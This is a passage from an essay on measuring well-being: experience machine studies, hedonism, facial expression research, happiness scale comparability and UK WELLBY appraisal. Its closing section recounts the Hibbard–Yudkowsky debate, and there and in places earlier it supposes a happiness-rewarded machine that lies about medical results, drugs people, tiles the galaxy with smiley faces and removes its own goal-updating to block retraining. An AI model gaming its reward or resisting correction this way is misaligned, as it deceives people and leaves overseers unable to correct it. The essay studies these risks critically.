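| Nozick's 1974 version (Weijers) | 84% |
| Already in the machine; real life is in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Already in the machine; real life is a rich artist's in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Already in the machine; nothing said about real life (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Already in the machine; real life is very different (De Brigard) | 41% |
| Already in the machine; real life means starting again (Smith) | 29% |

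The prison version proves little, since hardly anyone would go to prison for the sake of reality. The artist version is much harder for Nozick to explain, because half the students turned down reality even though they would have been rich there.

Smith thought that some of those who chose to stay in the machine had a good reason. He criticised De Brigard's small groups, of about 24 students each, and pointed out that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. *Experience machine experiments* notes that wanting to keep one's relationships may be rational. But if the friends in the machine are simulations, someone who stays for them is still choosing an illusion, which is a difficulty for Nozick's argument.

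Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking students to advise a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. In an early run in 2011, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect for good, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when the story left out this history, a difference of borderline statistical significance. In that run, Boris still made his own decisions inside the machine. Weijers later changed the story so that Boris would only seem to make them, and concluded that the final version gives no strong evidence for or against theories based on states of mind.

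De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the people they meet there are real.

After these experiments, the experience machine alone isn't a good enough reason to reject hedonism. But they don't show that hedonism is true, since two in five students still wanted Boris to live in reality. The disagreement also matters when choosing a measure, because some people seem to care about reality for its own sake, and a measure of happiness leaves that out.

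### Harms that nobody feels

The same dispute arises over more ordinary illusions. In *Welfare as Happiness*, Buccafusco, Bronsteen and Masur (2010) defend the view that well-being is happiness, and hold that an event that never affects someone's experience, even indirectly, cannot make that person's life go worse. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who read the paper before it appeared in print, objected in *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009) with the case of a man whose friends mock him without his ever realising it. Chappell thinks anyone who cares about this man has reason to hope, for his sake, that it isn't happening.

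In a comment on Chappell's post, John Bronsteen argued that in real life mockery nearly always affects its victim eventually, because the mockers treat him worse or he hears what they said. Readers can't quite forget this, even when told to. This explains much of the discomfort, but it doesn't explain how people react once they find out. A woman who learns that her friends despised her for ten years is usually angry about all ten, including the years when she noticed nothing. Sumner takes such anger as a sign that the truth about her friendships had mattered to her all along.

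Bronsteen and his co-authors have a good example of their own, in which Sheila, an environmentalist, hopes that a rare squirrel in Sri Lanka will survive. If it does and she never hears of it, her desire is fulfilled, but her life seems no better. Chappell answers, following Parfit, that only desires about one's own life count. If Sheila had spent years protecting the squirrels before losing touch with them, he thinks most people would say that their survival mattered to how her life went. Bronsteen thinks their survival would not matter to it. Both rely mostly on intuition here, and Bronsteen suggested looking for an empirical test that both sides could accept.

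### Contentment in bad circumstances

People can also be content with a real life that is going badly, which is why Sen worried about adaptive preferences. *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) gives examples such as a landless labourer and a wife under her husband's control, who learn to enjoy small mercies partly because constant grief would be unbearable. Measures of happiness or satisfied desire therefore greatly understate their deprivation.

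Sen's evidence includes a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were one of the most deprived groups in India. Sen concluded that the widows had come to accept their condition as normal.

The survey asked about health, however, and some widows may have felt ill but thought it improper or useless to complain. If so, they had adapted what they said more than how they felt, and a machine that analyzed their faces might have detected the difference. Adaptation is also far from complete, since people in poor countries rate their lives much lower on average than people in rich ones.

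A committed hedonist can accept Sen's facts but deny his conclusion. If the labourer feels as good as his landlord, the hedonist will say that the two are equally well off, but that the labourer suffers an injustice. This view is consistent, but it would satisfy few people who had the power to improve the labourer's life, and it might not satisfy the labourer himself once he had seen how his landlord lived.

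### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

Sumner keeps happiness central to well-being without accepting every report of contentment. In his 1992 article he agrees with the hedonists that nothing can make a person's life better or worse without affecting their experience. But he thinks happiness is more than pleasant feeling. He writes that his life is going well for him when he can "endorse or affirm it in terms of my own priorities".

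Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) adds two conditions. The endorsement must be informed, so that it would survive learning the relevant facts. It must also be autonomous, so the values behind it must be the person's own and not the result of indoctrination or an oppressive upbringing. Sumner holds that well-being is authentic happiness, meaning happiness that meets both conditions.

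The first condition deals with deception attractively, because the person's own reaction determines which facts are relevant. Suppose a woman is happily married and doesn't know that her husband is having an affair. Her happiness is not fully informed if she would be devastated to learn of it, but if she wouldn't mind, the affair makes no difference to her well-being. The second condition deals with Sen's labourer if a lifetime of subordination has shaped his expectations.

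Someone would still have to certify that a person's happiness is authentic. The only sure way to test whether the wife would still be happy if she knew the truth is to tell her, which may end her happiness. Otherwise an official or a machine has to guess. Autonomy is harder to judge, because everyone gets their values from somewhere. A nun who went to a convent school and a banker whose father was a banker both want what their upbringing taught them to want. An official who thinks religious life is oppressive would discount the nun's happiness and accept the banker's.

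Sumner would treat people's own assessments as authoritative unless there is a particular reason to doubt them. This is a sensible rule for a government because it puts the burden of proof on the official. But the reasons for doubt would mostly concern poor and powerless people, so officials would overrule them more often than anyone else. The best judge of an assessment may be the same person later on. The woman who told Turn2us that she had once thought domestic abuse was normal could say with some authority that her earlier satisfaction should not have counted, but officials measuring happiness need her answer at the time.

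### Pleasure, meaning and life satisfaction

Psychologists disagree about this too. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (2001) divides research on well-being into two traditions. In the hedonic tradition, well-being is happiness, which researchers usually measure by combining life satisfaction with how much good mood and how little bad mood people report. In the eudaimonic tradition, named after Aristotle's word for living well, well-being is finding meaning and realising one's potential. The psychologist Carol Ryff, for example, measures autonomy, personal growth, self-acceptance, purpose, mastery and good relationships.

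Ryan and Deci think that well-being includes both feeling good and having growth and purpose. A medical student might score high on growth and purpose but be tired and anxious most days, and the reverse might be true of a man who has retired early to sit in the sun. They report a study of 18 measures of well-being and mental health that found two clusters, one around happiness and satisfaction and the other around personal growth, which were only moderately related.

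This is another reason to doubt Hibbard's remark that all these psychologists are looking for the causes of long-term life satisfaction. Ryan and Deci put life satisfaction on the hedonic side, and researchers in the other tradition are trying to explain something that can vary separately from it.

Hibbard could fairly reply that the life satisfaction question lets people apply their own standards. If the medical student cares most about growth and purpose, she can give her life an 8 despite being tired. The question covers meaning to the extent that each person values it. It doesn't cover meaning as Aristotle understood it, because he would say that a gifted man who wastes his talents is missing something whether or not he minds. Someone who wants people to judge their own lives would count that omission in favour of life satisfaction.

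### People who prefer something else to happiness

Hibbard chose happiness mainly because he thought it the choice that best values human freedom. Bronsteen and his co-authors similarly object to objective lists because a person's own view of their good does not determine what is good for them. Chappell replies, much as Plant does, that hedonism can also go against a person's own view, as it does for anyone who cares more about truth than happiness. He calls hedonism a kind of objective list theory, "just with a much shorter list".

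Suppose a man whose mother died of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, wants a test to learn whether he will get it too, even though he knows a bad result would make him miserable. His sister would rather not know. A formula that gives points for knowledge would favour telling them both, against the sister's wishes. A machine rewarded for happiness would do best to tell them both that they are healthy, whatever their test results, even though the brother wants the truth.

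Sumner makes the same objection to the classical hedonists. Some thought of pleasure as a particular feeling, so they had to say people should always prefer more of it. Others counted any experience a person likes as pleasure, so they had to say people should be indifferent between truth and an equally enjoyable illusion. He argues that both views take from people the authority to decide which goods to pursue.

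In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) opposes the economists who want policy to aim at making people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. He finds happiness too ambiguous, and the objections to identifying it with welfare too serious, for economists to make the change. A measure based on preferences would respect the freedom of both the brother and the sister. But it would also follow preferences that rest on ignorance or have adapted to poverty, so it would have some of the problems Sen described.

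Defenders of the view that happiness is well-being can answer that people sometimes knowingly give up well-being for something else. Korva's life as a vegetarian, for example, was morally better but worse for her. Heathwood says that people who devote themselves to mastering a difficult skill, such as jazz trombone, also sacrifice their own well-being. Measuring that loss doesn't override their choice, just as recording a donation on a bank statement doesn't override the decision to give. Bronsteen likewise says that his theory covers only what well-being is, not whether anyone may force it on people.

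This works well for a philosopher who only wants to describe well-being, but it doesn't help Hibbard much. A machine rewarded for happiness would try to talk Korva out of her sacrifice if it predicted she would be happier eating meat.

A better answer from Hibbard's supporters is that happiness at least varies with a person's own values. A list gives the brother and the sister the same points for knowledge, while a measure of happiness would register that he is restless without an answer and she is calm. But it reflects the brother's values only through his feelings, so a convincing lie would score as well as the truth. Sumner's first condition would rule out the lie, but somebody would have to apply it.

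The freedom a happiness measure leaves people therefore depends partly on how often their values conflict with their happiness. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler distinguishes between using happiness surveys as evidence of what people prefer and as evidence of what they experience. Only the first use could support Hibbard's claim about freedom, and only if people generally prefer what they expect to make them happier.

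### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this with 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone poll and 633 Cornell University students. Respondents read up to ten scenarios from a set of 13, each with two options. One scenario offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

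The two answers agreed 83% of the time. When they differed, they usually differed in a consistent direction. The table gives results for Cornell students and leaves out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Expected to be happier with | But chose | Share | Share doing the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a passion | A practical career | 35% | 3% |
| More sleep | More income | 23% | 1% |
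| A more sociable college | A more selective college | 22% | 3% |
| Going to a concert | Going to a birthday | 15% | 7% |
| Visiting family | Saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple | An orange | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the apple and the orange as a check, because they expected people to choose the snack they would enjoy more. Students' choices differed most from their expected happiness over careers, where 38% chose the option they expected to make them less happy. The researchers based that scenario, and several others, on the decisions students had named as most important in their lives. A happiness measure would therefore fit people's choices about snacks but conflict most often with the choices in which freedom matters most.

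Still, expected happiness predicted choices far better than anything else the researchers asked about. It accounted for 38% of the variation in how strongly students preferred one option. Eleven other aspects of life, including health, family happiness and social status, together accounted for 21%, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41%. A one-point rise in expected happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point scale of choice, compared with 0.12 for sense of purpose and 0.08 for control over one's life. Purpose is a eudaimonic good, so its separate effect suggests that expected happiness doesn't fully capture it.

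The results also support Hibbard's move from happiness to life satisfaction. The Denver patients' choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction in 11% of cases, and with each of two measures of happiness in 17%.

Asking people both questions may have exaggerated the conflict, because some respondents may assume that two questions call for different answers. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by asking some people only one of the questions. The average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier then fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The choices were also hypothetical.

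It is less clear why people chose against their expected happiness. In all seven scenarios that involved money, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. They may have wanted it for their families or their independence. But the psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues think that, when choosing, people give too little weight to feelings and too much to things they can count, such as dollars. If so, measuring happiness would sometimes correct a mistake that people would be glad to avoid. People also did not always put duty first. In a scenario that set a concert against a duty, 12% of the Denver patients expected to be happier doing their duty but chose the concert, while 7% did the reverse.

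The mistake theory fits some of these choices better than others. Someone who takes the higher salary may have forgotten how miserable it is to be tired. But a student who says she would be happier following her passion, and still picks the practical career, has already taken her happiness into account. A machine rewarded for that happiness would still steer her towards her passion.

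## Whether one person's expressed happiness can be compared with another's

A machine that gives priority to the least happy people, as Hibbard wanted, has to identify them. It could learn from one woman's expressions alone that she prefers Saturdays to Mondays, but to determine whether she needs help more than her neighbour does, it must compare her expressions with his. That comparison will be inaccurate if one of them smiles more readily, or gives higher marks out of ten, for the same feeling.

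### Reading faces and voices

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on how people's faces express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance predicts, but they show the same emotion in very different ways across cultures and situations, and even within one situation. The same expression can also accompany several emotions or none, so someone who scowls may only be concentrating. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), lead author Lisa Feldman Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry.

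*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reports similar figures from a pooled analysis of 76 earlier studies, in which people showed the expected expression about 22% of the time. The correlation between face and feeling was 0.31, so differences in people's faces account for only about a tenth of the differences in what they feel. The paper's own study analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. This slightly helps Hibbard's case, since happiness is among the easier emotions to read, but actors pose to be understood.

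Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that most research on expressions has used posed faces. Such studies can show how observers interpret a face, but not what the person felt. Hibbard's recogniser would have a similar weakness, because it would learn from experts' labels. If a shop assistant smiled through a miserable shift and an expert labelled her happy, the machine would learn the expert's mistake. Its trainers could avoid this by asking her how she felt, but then the machine would depend on her report.

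Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, studied more natural expressions. They filmed 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, talking about times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought each emotion showed most. For eight of the emotions, including amusement and elation, smiling was more common than across the recordings as a whole. Nine others, including gratitude, pride and hope, had different signs, such as raised eyebrows or a raised chin. The researchers found no distinctive facial movement for the remaining five, which included awe and admiration.

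These differences were small, and people smiled a lot whatever they were talking about. The study also left out calm and peacefulness because such feelings last longer than a typical emotion. This omission matters for judging life satisfaction from faces, since a satisfied person probably spends more time calm than elated. When a trained human coder checked a sample of the clips, the software had scored only 10 of the 25 facial movements accurately enough to use.

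Facial expressions are more informative about groups than about individuals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study, recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 videos. Average expressions predicted average feelings about a video very well, but individuals varied a lot, and many expressions were subtler in Japan. A machine could learn from such expressions which videos people enjoy, but if it judged pleasure by the size of a smile, it would tend to underestimate how much Japanese viewers enjoyed them.

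Vocal cues do not correspond simply to emotions either. Barrett and colleagues quote the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who think many emotions have typical expressions but accept that no set of facial movements or vocal cues accompanies every experience of an emotion.

### Why a 7 may not equal a 7

Economists long doubted that one person's reported happiness could be compared with another's. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts how they came to define "utility" by people's preferences and largely gave up on measuring feelings, until interest returned in the 1970s.

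Suppose Lena and Marek feel the same about their lives, and a survey asks them to rate their lives out of 10. Lena thinks a 10 is for a life without disappointments, so she answers 7. Marek thinks a 10 is for anyone with no serious complaints, and he answers 9. A government that helps whoever scores lower will help Lena, although she is no worse off than Marek. If Marek's life then gets worse and he drops to 8, he will be less happy than Lena but still have the higher score.

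Such habits may be partly cultural. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found that countries' average well-being scores are related to the pass marks in their schools. Habits also vary within countries. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some people use only a few prominent numbers on the scale, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does so. Ignoring this habit understates the benefit of education, which helps explain why some studies that adjusted for income found that schooling adds little to life satisfaction or even reduces it.

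### How stretching the scale can reverse a ranking

Even if everyone used a happiness scale in the same way, the steps between its answers might not be equal. Many American surveys, for example, ask people whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and the gap in happiness between the first two answers might be larger or smaller than the gap between the last two. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that unequal steps can reverse the ranking of two groups' average happiness.

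| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if answers count as 0, 1, 2 | Average if answers count as 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Thornton | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Ashby is happier if the steps between answers are equal, but Thornton is happier if the step up to "very happy" is twice as large as the one below it. Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the right order, and the answers do not show which scoring is correct.

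Two people who both say they are "pretty happy" may differ in how happy they are. Without some assumption about how happiness is distributed, a researcher using a three-answer scale can be sure that one group is happier on average only if three conditions hold. Nobody in the happier group can give the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group can give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. In an online appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known areas of happiness research and found no pair of groups that met these conditions.

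Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, someone can replace each level of happiness h with e^(ch), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean m and variance v (the square of its standard deviation) then has an average of e^(cm + c²v/2), so a wider spread raises the average. If the group with the lower mean has the larger variance, it overtakes the other once c exceeds

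2 × (difference in means) / (difference in variances)

Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the other has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.21. The ranking reverses when c passes 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. At that point, happiness would still be less skewed than income in America, where about 74% of people have less than the average. Bond and Lang see no good reason to think happiness must be more evenly spread than income.

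One of their nine cases is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness in the United States did not rise as incomes grew. They find that happiness also became less spread out as incomes grew, so average happiness did rise with income if the steps at the bottom of the scale are large enough. But the scale has to be stretched nearly three times as much before the rise becomes even weakly statistically significant, so this reversal isn't very convincing.

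Where a survey offered at least four answers, Bond and Lang could also test whether different groups used the scale in the same way, assuming that happiness followed a bell curve or a stretched version of one. Every test rejected the idea that they did. In Medical Xpress (2019), Kevin Lang recommends that governments look instead at measures such as suicide, illness and how long people live. Timothy Bond calls a single summary score "a really seductive thing" but usually not the best policy. Their advice would take a government back towards designed measures, whose designers also have to decide how much each step up the scale counts. The HDI does this for income by using its logarithm, a choice that anyone can look up.

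### What the answers predict

If people rated their satisfaction carelessly, their ratings would do little to predict what they did next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with data on about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. They examined how people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health in one year related to whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next.

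The lower people's satisfaction scores, the more likely they were to leave. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, work, education and family, though often by a tiny margin. For moving house in Britain, the satisfaction model explained 17.7% of the variation and the other model 17.3%.

The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily from one score to the next, which is some evidence that the steps are roughly equal. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody can check separately whether the chance of leaving falls steadily as dissatisfaction itself falls. The more careful versions of the analysis follow the same people over time, so they support comparing Lena's 7 with her own 6 last year more than comparing it with Marek's 9.

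In 2004 Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that results barely changed whether researchers treated the steps on a happiness scale as equal or used methods meant only for ranked answers. Fabian et al. (2024) show that the two standard methods depend on closely related assumptions in most applications, so their agreement is unsurprising and less reassuring than it once seemed.

### How much stretching it would take

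Bond and Lang show that a ranking can reverse, but they don't show whether anyone uses the scale unevenly enough to reverse it. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) took up this challenge in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, and later worked out when stretching the steps can reverse a result. In the example above, Ashby has more people who are at least pretty happy (nine to six), but fewer who are very happy (one to three). If Ashby had been ahead on both counts, changing the size of the steps could not have put Thornton ahead.

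Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, then measured how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse a ranking. Their index of unevenness is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. Ashby and Thornton swap ranks when the upper step is one and a half times the size of the lower, an index of 0.2.

They surveyed 1,127 British and American adults in April 2026 to find out how people use a scale. Respondents first rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then dragged markers along a line to show how far apart the numbers had seemed to them. Among the 883 who passed the survey's checks, the average index was 0.174. Other methods gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24. One of these compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their actual heights. Most people therefore seem to use fairly even steps, although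 a close result like Ashby's could still be at risk.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalysed 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About a quarter of the results could change direction if the steps on the response scale were stretched by a plausible amount, and about 60% could if any amount of stretching was allowed. Precise estimates were much less sensitive to stretching. Roughly 95% of the results significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level however the steps were stretched.

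Comparisons between two effects were much less reliable. The finding that unemployment makes people less satisfied usually held, but estimates of how much extra income would make up for it changed considerably even when the satisfaction scale was stretched by plausible amounts. A government can probably use such research to conclude that unemployment is bad for people, but should be much more careful about using it to put a price on the harm.

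### Calibrating people with grey circles

Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside the possibility that Lena and Marek use the same scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues address it with calibration questions, which ought to have the same answer for everyone. Some show a picture and ask, for example, how dark a grey circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Others describe a situation, such as someone's ability to remember things, and ask people to rate it as if it were their own. If one person gives higher numbers than another for the same circles and situations, the first person may also give higher numbers for the same level of happiness.

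The researchers put 18 of these questions to Americans on Mechanical Turk and kept the 3,358 respondents who passed their quality checks. They found that two numbers describe a person's scale use fairly well. The "shifter" is how many points higher or lower than average the person tends to answer, and the "stretcher" is how widely they spread their answers. Both work around a centre of about 60:

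score = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (average person's score − 60)

The shifter has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6. Suppose two people are in a state that the average person would rate at 80. One has a shifter of 8 and a stretcher of 1, and answers 60 + 8 + (1 × 20) = 88. The other has a shifter of −8 and a stretcher of 0.6, and answers 60 − 8 + (0.6 × 20) = 64. Their answers differ by 24 points even though they are equally happy.

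Correcting for how each person uses the response scale made little difference to the link between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income or marriage. The correction mattered more for anxiety, because people's scale use differed more around the average anxiety score. The estimated inequality in well-being fell by more than half, but about four-fifths of that fall came from removing random errors in people's answers and the rest from correcting for scale use.

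Benjamin and colleagues also tested the method by asking people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. If the ratings tracked height perfectly, the link between the two would have a strength of 1. The correction raised the strength from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight.

Still, people who agree about a grey circle may judge a life quite differently. In comments for a workshop, Kaiser (2026) notes that the method assumes, among other things, that everyone perceives the calibration questions alike. Benjamin and colleagues accept that people may weigh the parts of their lives differently when they judge the whole, in which case shifting and stretching their life satisfaction scores will not make them comparable. They also estimate that only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. The Unjournal's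 *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) describes the paper as an interim version, with a revision to come.

The correction also works much better for groups than for individuals. Even with 18 questions, the estimates of one person's shifter and stretcher are too noisy to correct that person's score, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other group statistics instead. Characteristics such as age, income and education explain only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so most differences in scale use will average out within large groups. These differences are therefore a smaller problem for a government comparing two large groups than for one comparing Lena with Marek, or for a machine looking for the least happy person.

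### Adapting to a new life or to a new scale

People can also change how they use a happiness scale over their lives, which makes it harder to tell how far they adapt to what happens to them. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and his colleagues asked 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.0, the comparison group 3.8 and the accident victims 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, and the study had no ratings from before the accidents, so it doesn't prove the hedonic treadmill, although people often cite it as proof.

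Later studies followed the same people for years. Using German data, Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008) found that life satisfaction returned to about its earlier level after marriage, divorce, widowhood and the birth of a child, but that men hardly adapted to unemployment. Richard Lucas (2007) found that satisfaction fell and stayed lower after people developed a long-term disability.

Suppose a woman rates her life at 8, loses the use of her legs and drops to 4, then climbs back to 7 over three years. She may really feel almost as good as she did before. Or she may have started to judge her life against what she now thinks possible, so that a 10 means the best life someone who can't walk could hope for. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a change in how people use the scale could look like adaptation. If the first explanation is right, the accident did little lasting harm to her happiness,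 which makes such accidents less important to prevent.

One way to tell them apart is to ask people to look back. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum discussion, describes a study by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2020). They showed members of a German panel nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time, such as staying flat or rising and then falling. People picked the picture that best fitted their own lives, and their choices matched the scores they had given over the years very closely. If the injured woman had changed her scale without noticing, her scores would show a recovery, but she would probably remember a lasting fall. The match is therefore evidence that most people keep roughly the same scale. It is weaker evidence about people who have had a serious accident, since they would make up only a small part of such a panel. Some people may also remember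 their old answers better than their old feelings.

### The price of one point

The British government already adds up different people's life satisfaction scores. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, which officials have used since 2021 to compare the costs and benefits of policies, values a WELLBY at £13,000. *Measuring life satisfaction*, from the British housing charity HACT, gives the recommended range as £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the value the government places on a year of healthy life, and the higher one from research on how income affects life satisfaction. A briefing from CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, puts the central value at £15,920 in 2024 prices and notes that children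 have had no equivalent measure.

The 2021 guidance on well-being still seems to be in force. The government updated the Green Book, its main manual for judging spending, in February 2026. In June, an MP asked whether the Treasury would also update the well-being guidance. Rachel Reeves, as Chancellor, replied that the new Green Book reaffirmed the importance of well-being, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). She offered a meeting with a minister but did not announce an update.

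Suppose a mental health service raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.3 points for two years. That is 600 WELLBYs, worth about £9.6 million at the 2024 value. If the service costs less, it passes the test.

This sum treats everyone's points as equal. But if two patients both improve by an amount that the average person would report as one point, a patient with a stretcher of 0.6 will report 0.6 points and one with a stretcher of 1.4 will report 1.4. The Treasury's method would value the same improvement at about £9,600 for the first patient and £22,300 for the second. Over a thousand patients such differences should mostly cancel out, unless the service attracts people who use the scale unusually, as it might well do if being depressed affects how people use the scale.

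The method also treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one scheme would raise 100 people from 2 to 3 and another, at the same cost, would raise 110 people from 7 to 8. The Treasury's method ranks the second higher, by 110 WELLBYs to 100. But if the step from 2 to 3 is a fifth larger than the step from 7 to 8, the first scheme does more good, by 120 to 110. The Treasury's range of £10,000 to £16,000 doesn't account for this, because it reflects uncertainty about what a point is worth in money, and changing that value changes the value of both schemes in the same proportion.

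## What a powerful machine would do with either measure

British officials who add up WELLBYs can change people's answers only by ordinary means, such as paying for a mental health service. A much more powerful machine, rewarded for the same scores, could also forge the answers or rewire the people who give them. Yudkowsky raised this kind of objection with Hibbard for years, and in 2012 Hibbard accepted part of it.

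### The exchanges of 2002 and 2003

In December 2002, Hibbard told the SL4 mailing list that human happiness should reinforce everything a superintelligent machine learns to do. Yudkowsky had already objected that such a machine would break down once it could modify itself. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky must be imagining a machine without a model of the world. Yudkowsky replied later the same day that he had assumed such a model and that it made no difference.

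His argument starts with a machine that judges possible futures by its current goals. It could delete the part of itself that changes those goals in response to reward. If it keeps that part, its goals may change, and it will then do things that serve its current goals less well, so deletion is the better choice by its current goals. Suppose trainers have taught a machine to make people laugh and plan to teach it next week that some people want to be left alone. By the machine's current standard, the lesson would only reduce laughter, so the machine has a reason to prevent it.

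Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if people had goals beyond happiness, or if happiness turned out not to be what they wanted. He suggested that Hibbard's design had no way to recover from "philosophical errors by the programmers". This worry doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. UNDP was able to replace the HDI's average after twenty years, but a powerful machine might be able to prevent people from changing its measure.

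In May 2003, Hibbard proposed a draft law requiring "human happiness" as a learning machine's only initial value. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could satisfy this law with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

Hibbard answered with his comparison between a machine and a baby that learns to love its mother. He added that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

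Hibbard's example weakens his own argument. He cares about his wife, and the sound matters to him because it tells him how she is. A machine rewarded for detecting the sound would get just as much reward from the tape. A good model of the world would help it work out both what makes people happy and what else sets off the detector.

Giving heavy weight to the distant future doesn't help either. If each day's delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 every day forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A person who looks happy one day in four yields a total reward of about 25, while a mannequin with a permanent smile yields 100.

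### Tiny smiling faces

The best-known version of the charge appears in a draft chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006 for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built as the column described would tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not mistake a molecular drawing for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they describe a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a person.

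In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers call a result stupid when it is far from what they wanted. The machine does not review its code and reject it if it does the wrong thing, because the machine is the code. A network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs as the army program, could also have learned to spot cloudy days instead of tanks. A young machine can't make molecular faces, so nobody has occasion to teach it that such faces don't count. By the time it can make them, its trainers' frowns are a tiny part of its input.

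Yudkowsky then distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A machine can easily tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since the two images have different pixels, but deciding which of them belongs with the good examples requires information that is in neither image. Hibbard accepted the distinction and said that human consensus would provide the information. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people about such things would learn to agree about this too.

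I think this is Hibbard's best reply, because it makes agreement with people part of the training rather than relying on intelligence alone to produce it. The reply depends on a change he had already made to his design.

### Relearning happiness from people's agreement

By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted to fix the recogniser in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised as human agreed with it. The second would learn how to act in the world, and would be rewarded for human happiness as recognised by the first. He thought this safer than a fixed recogniser because the world was changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

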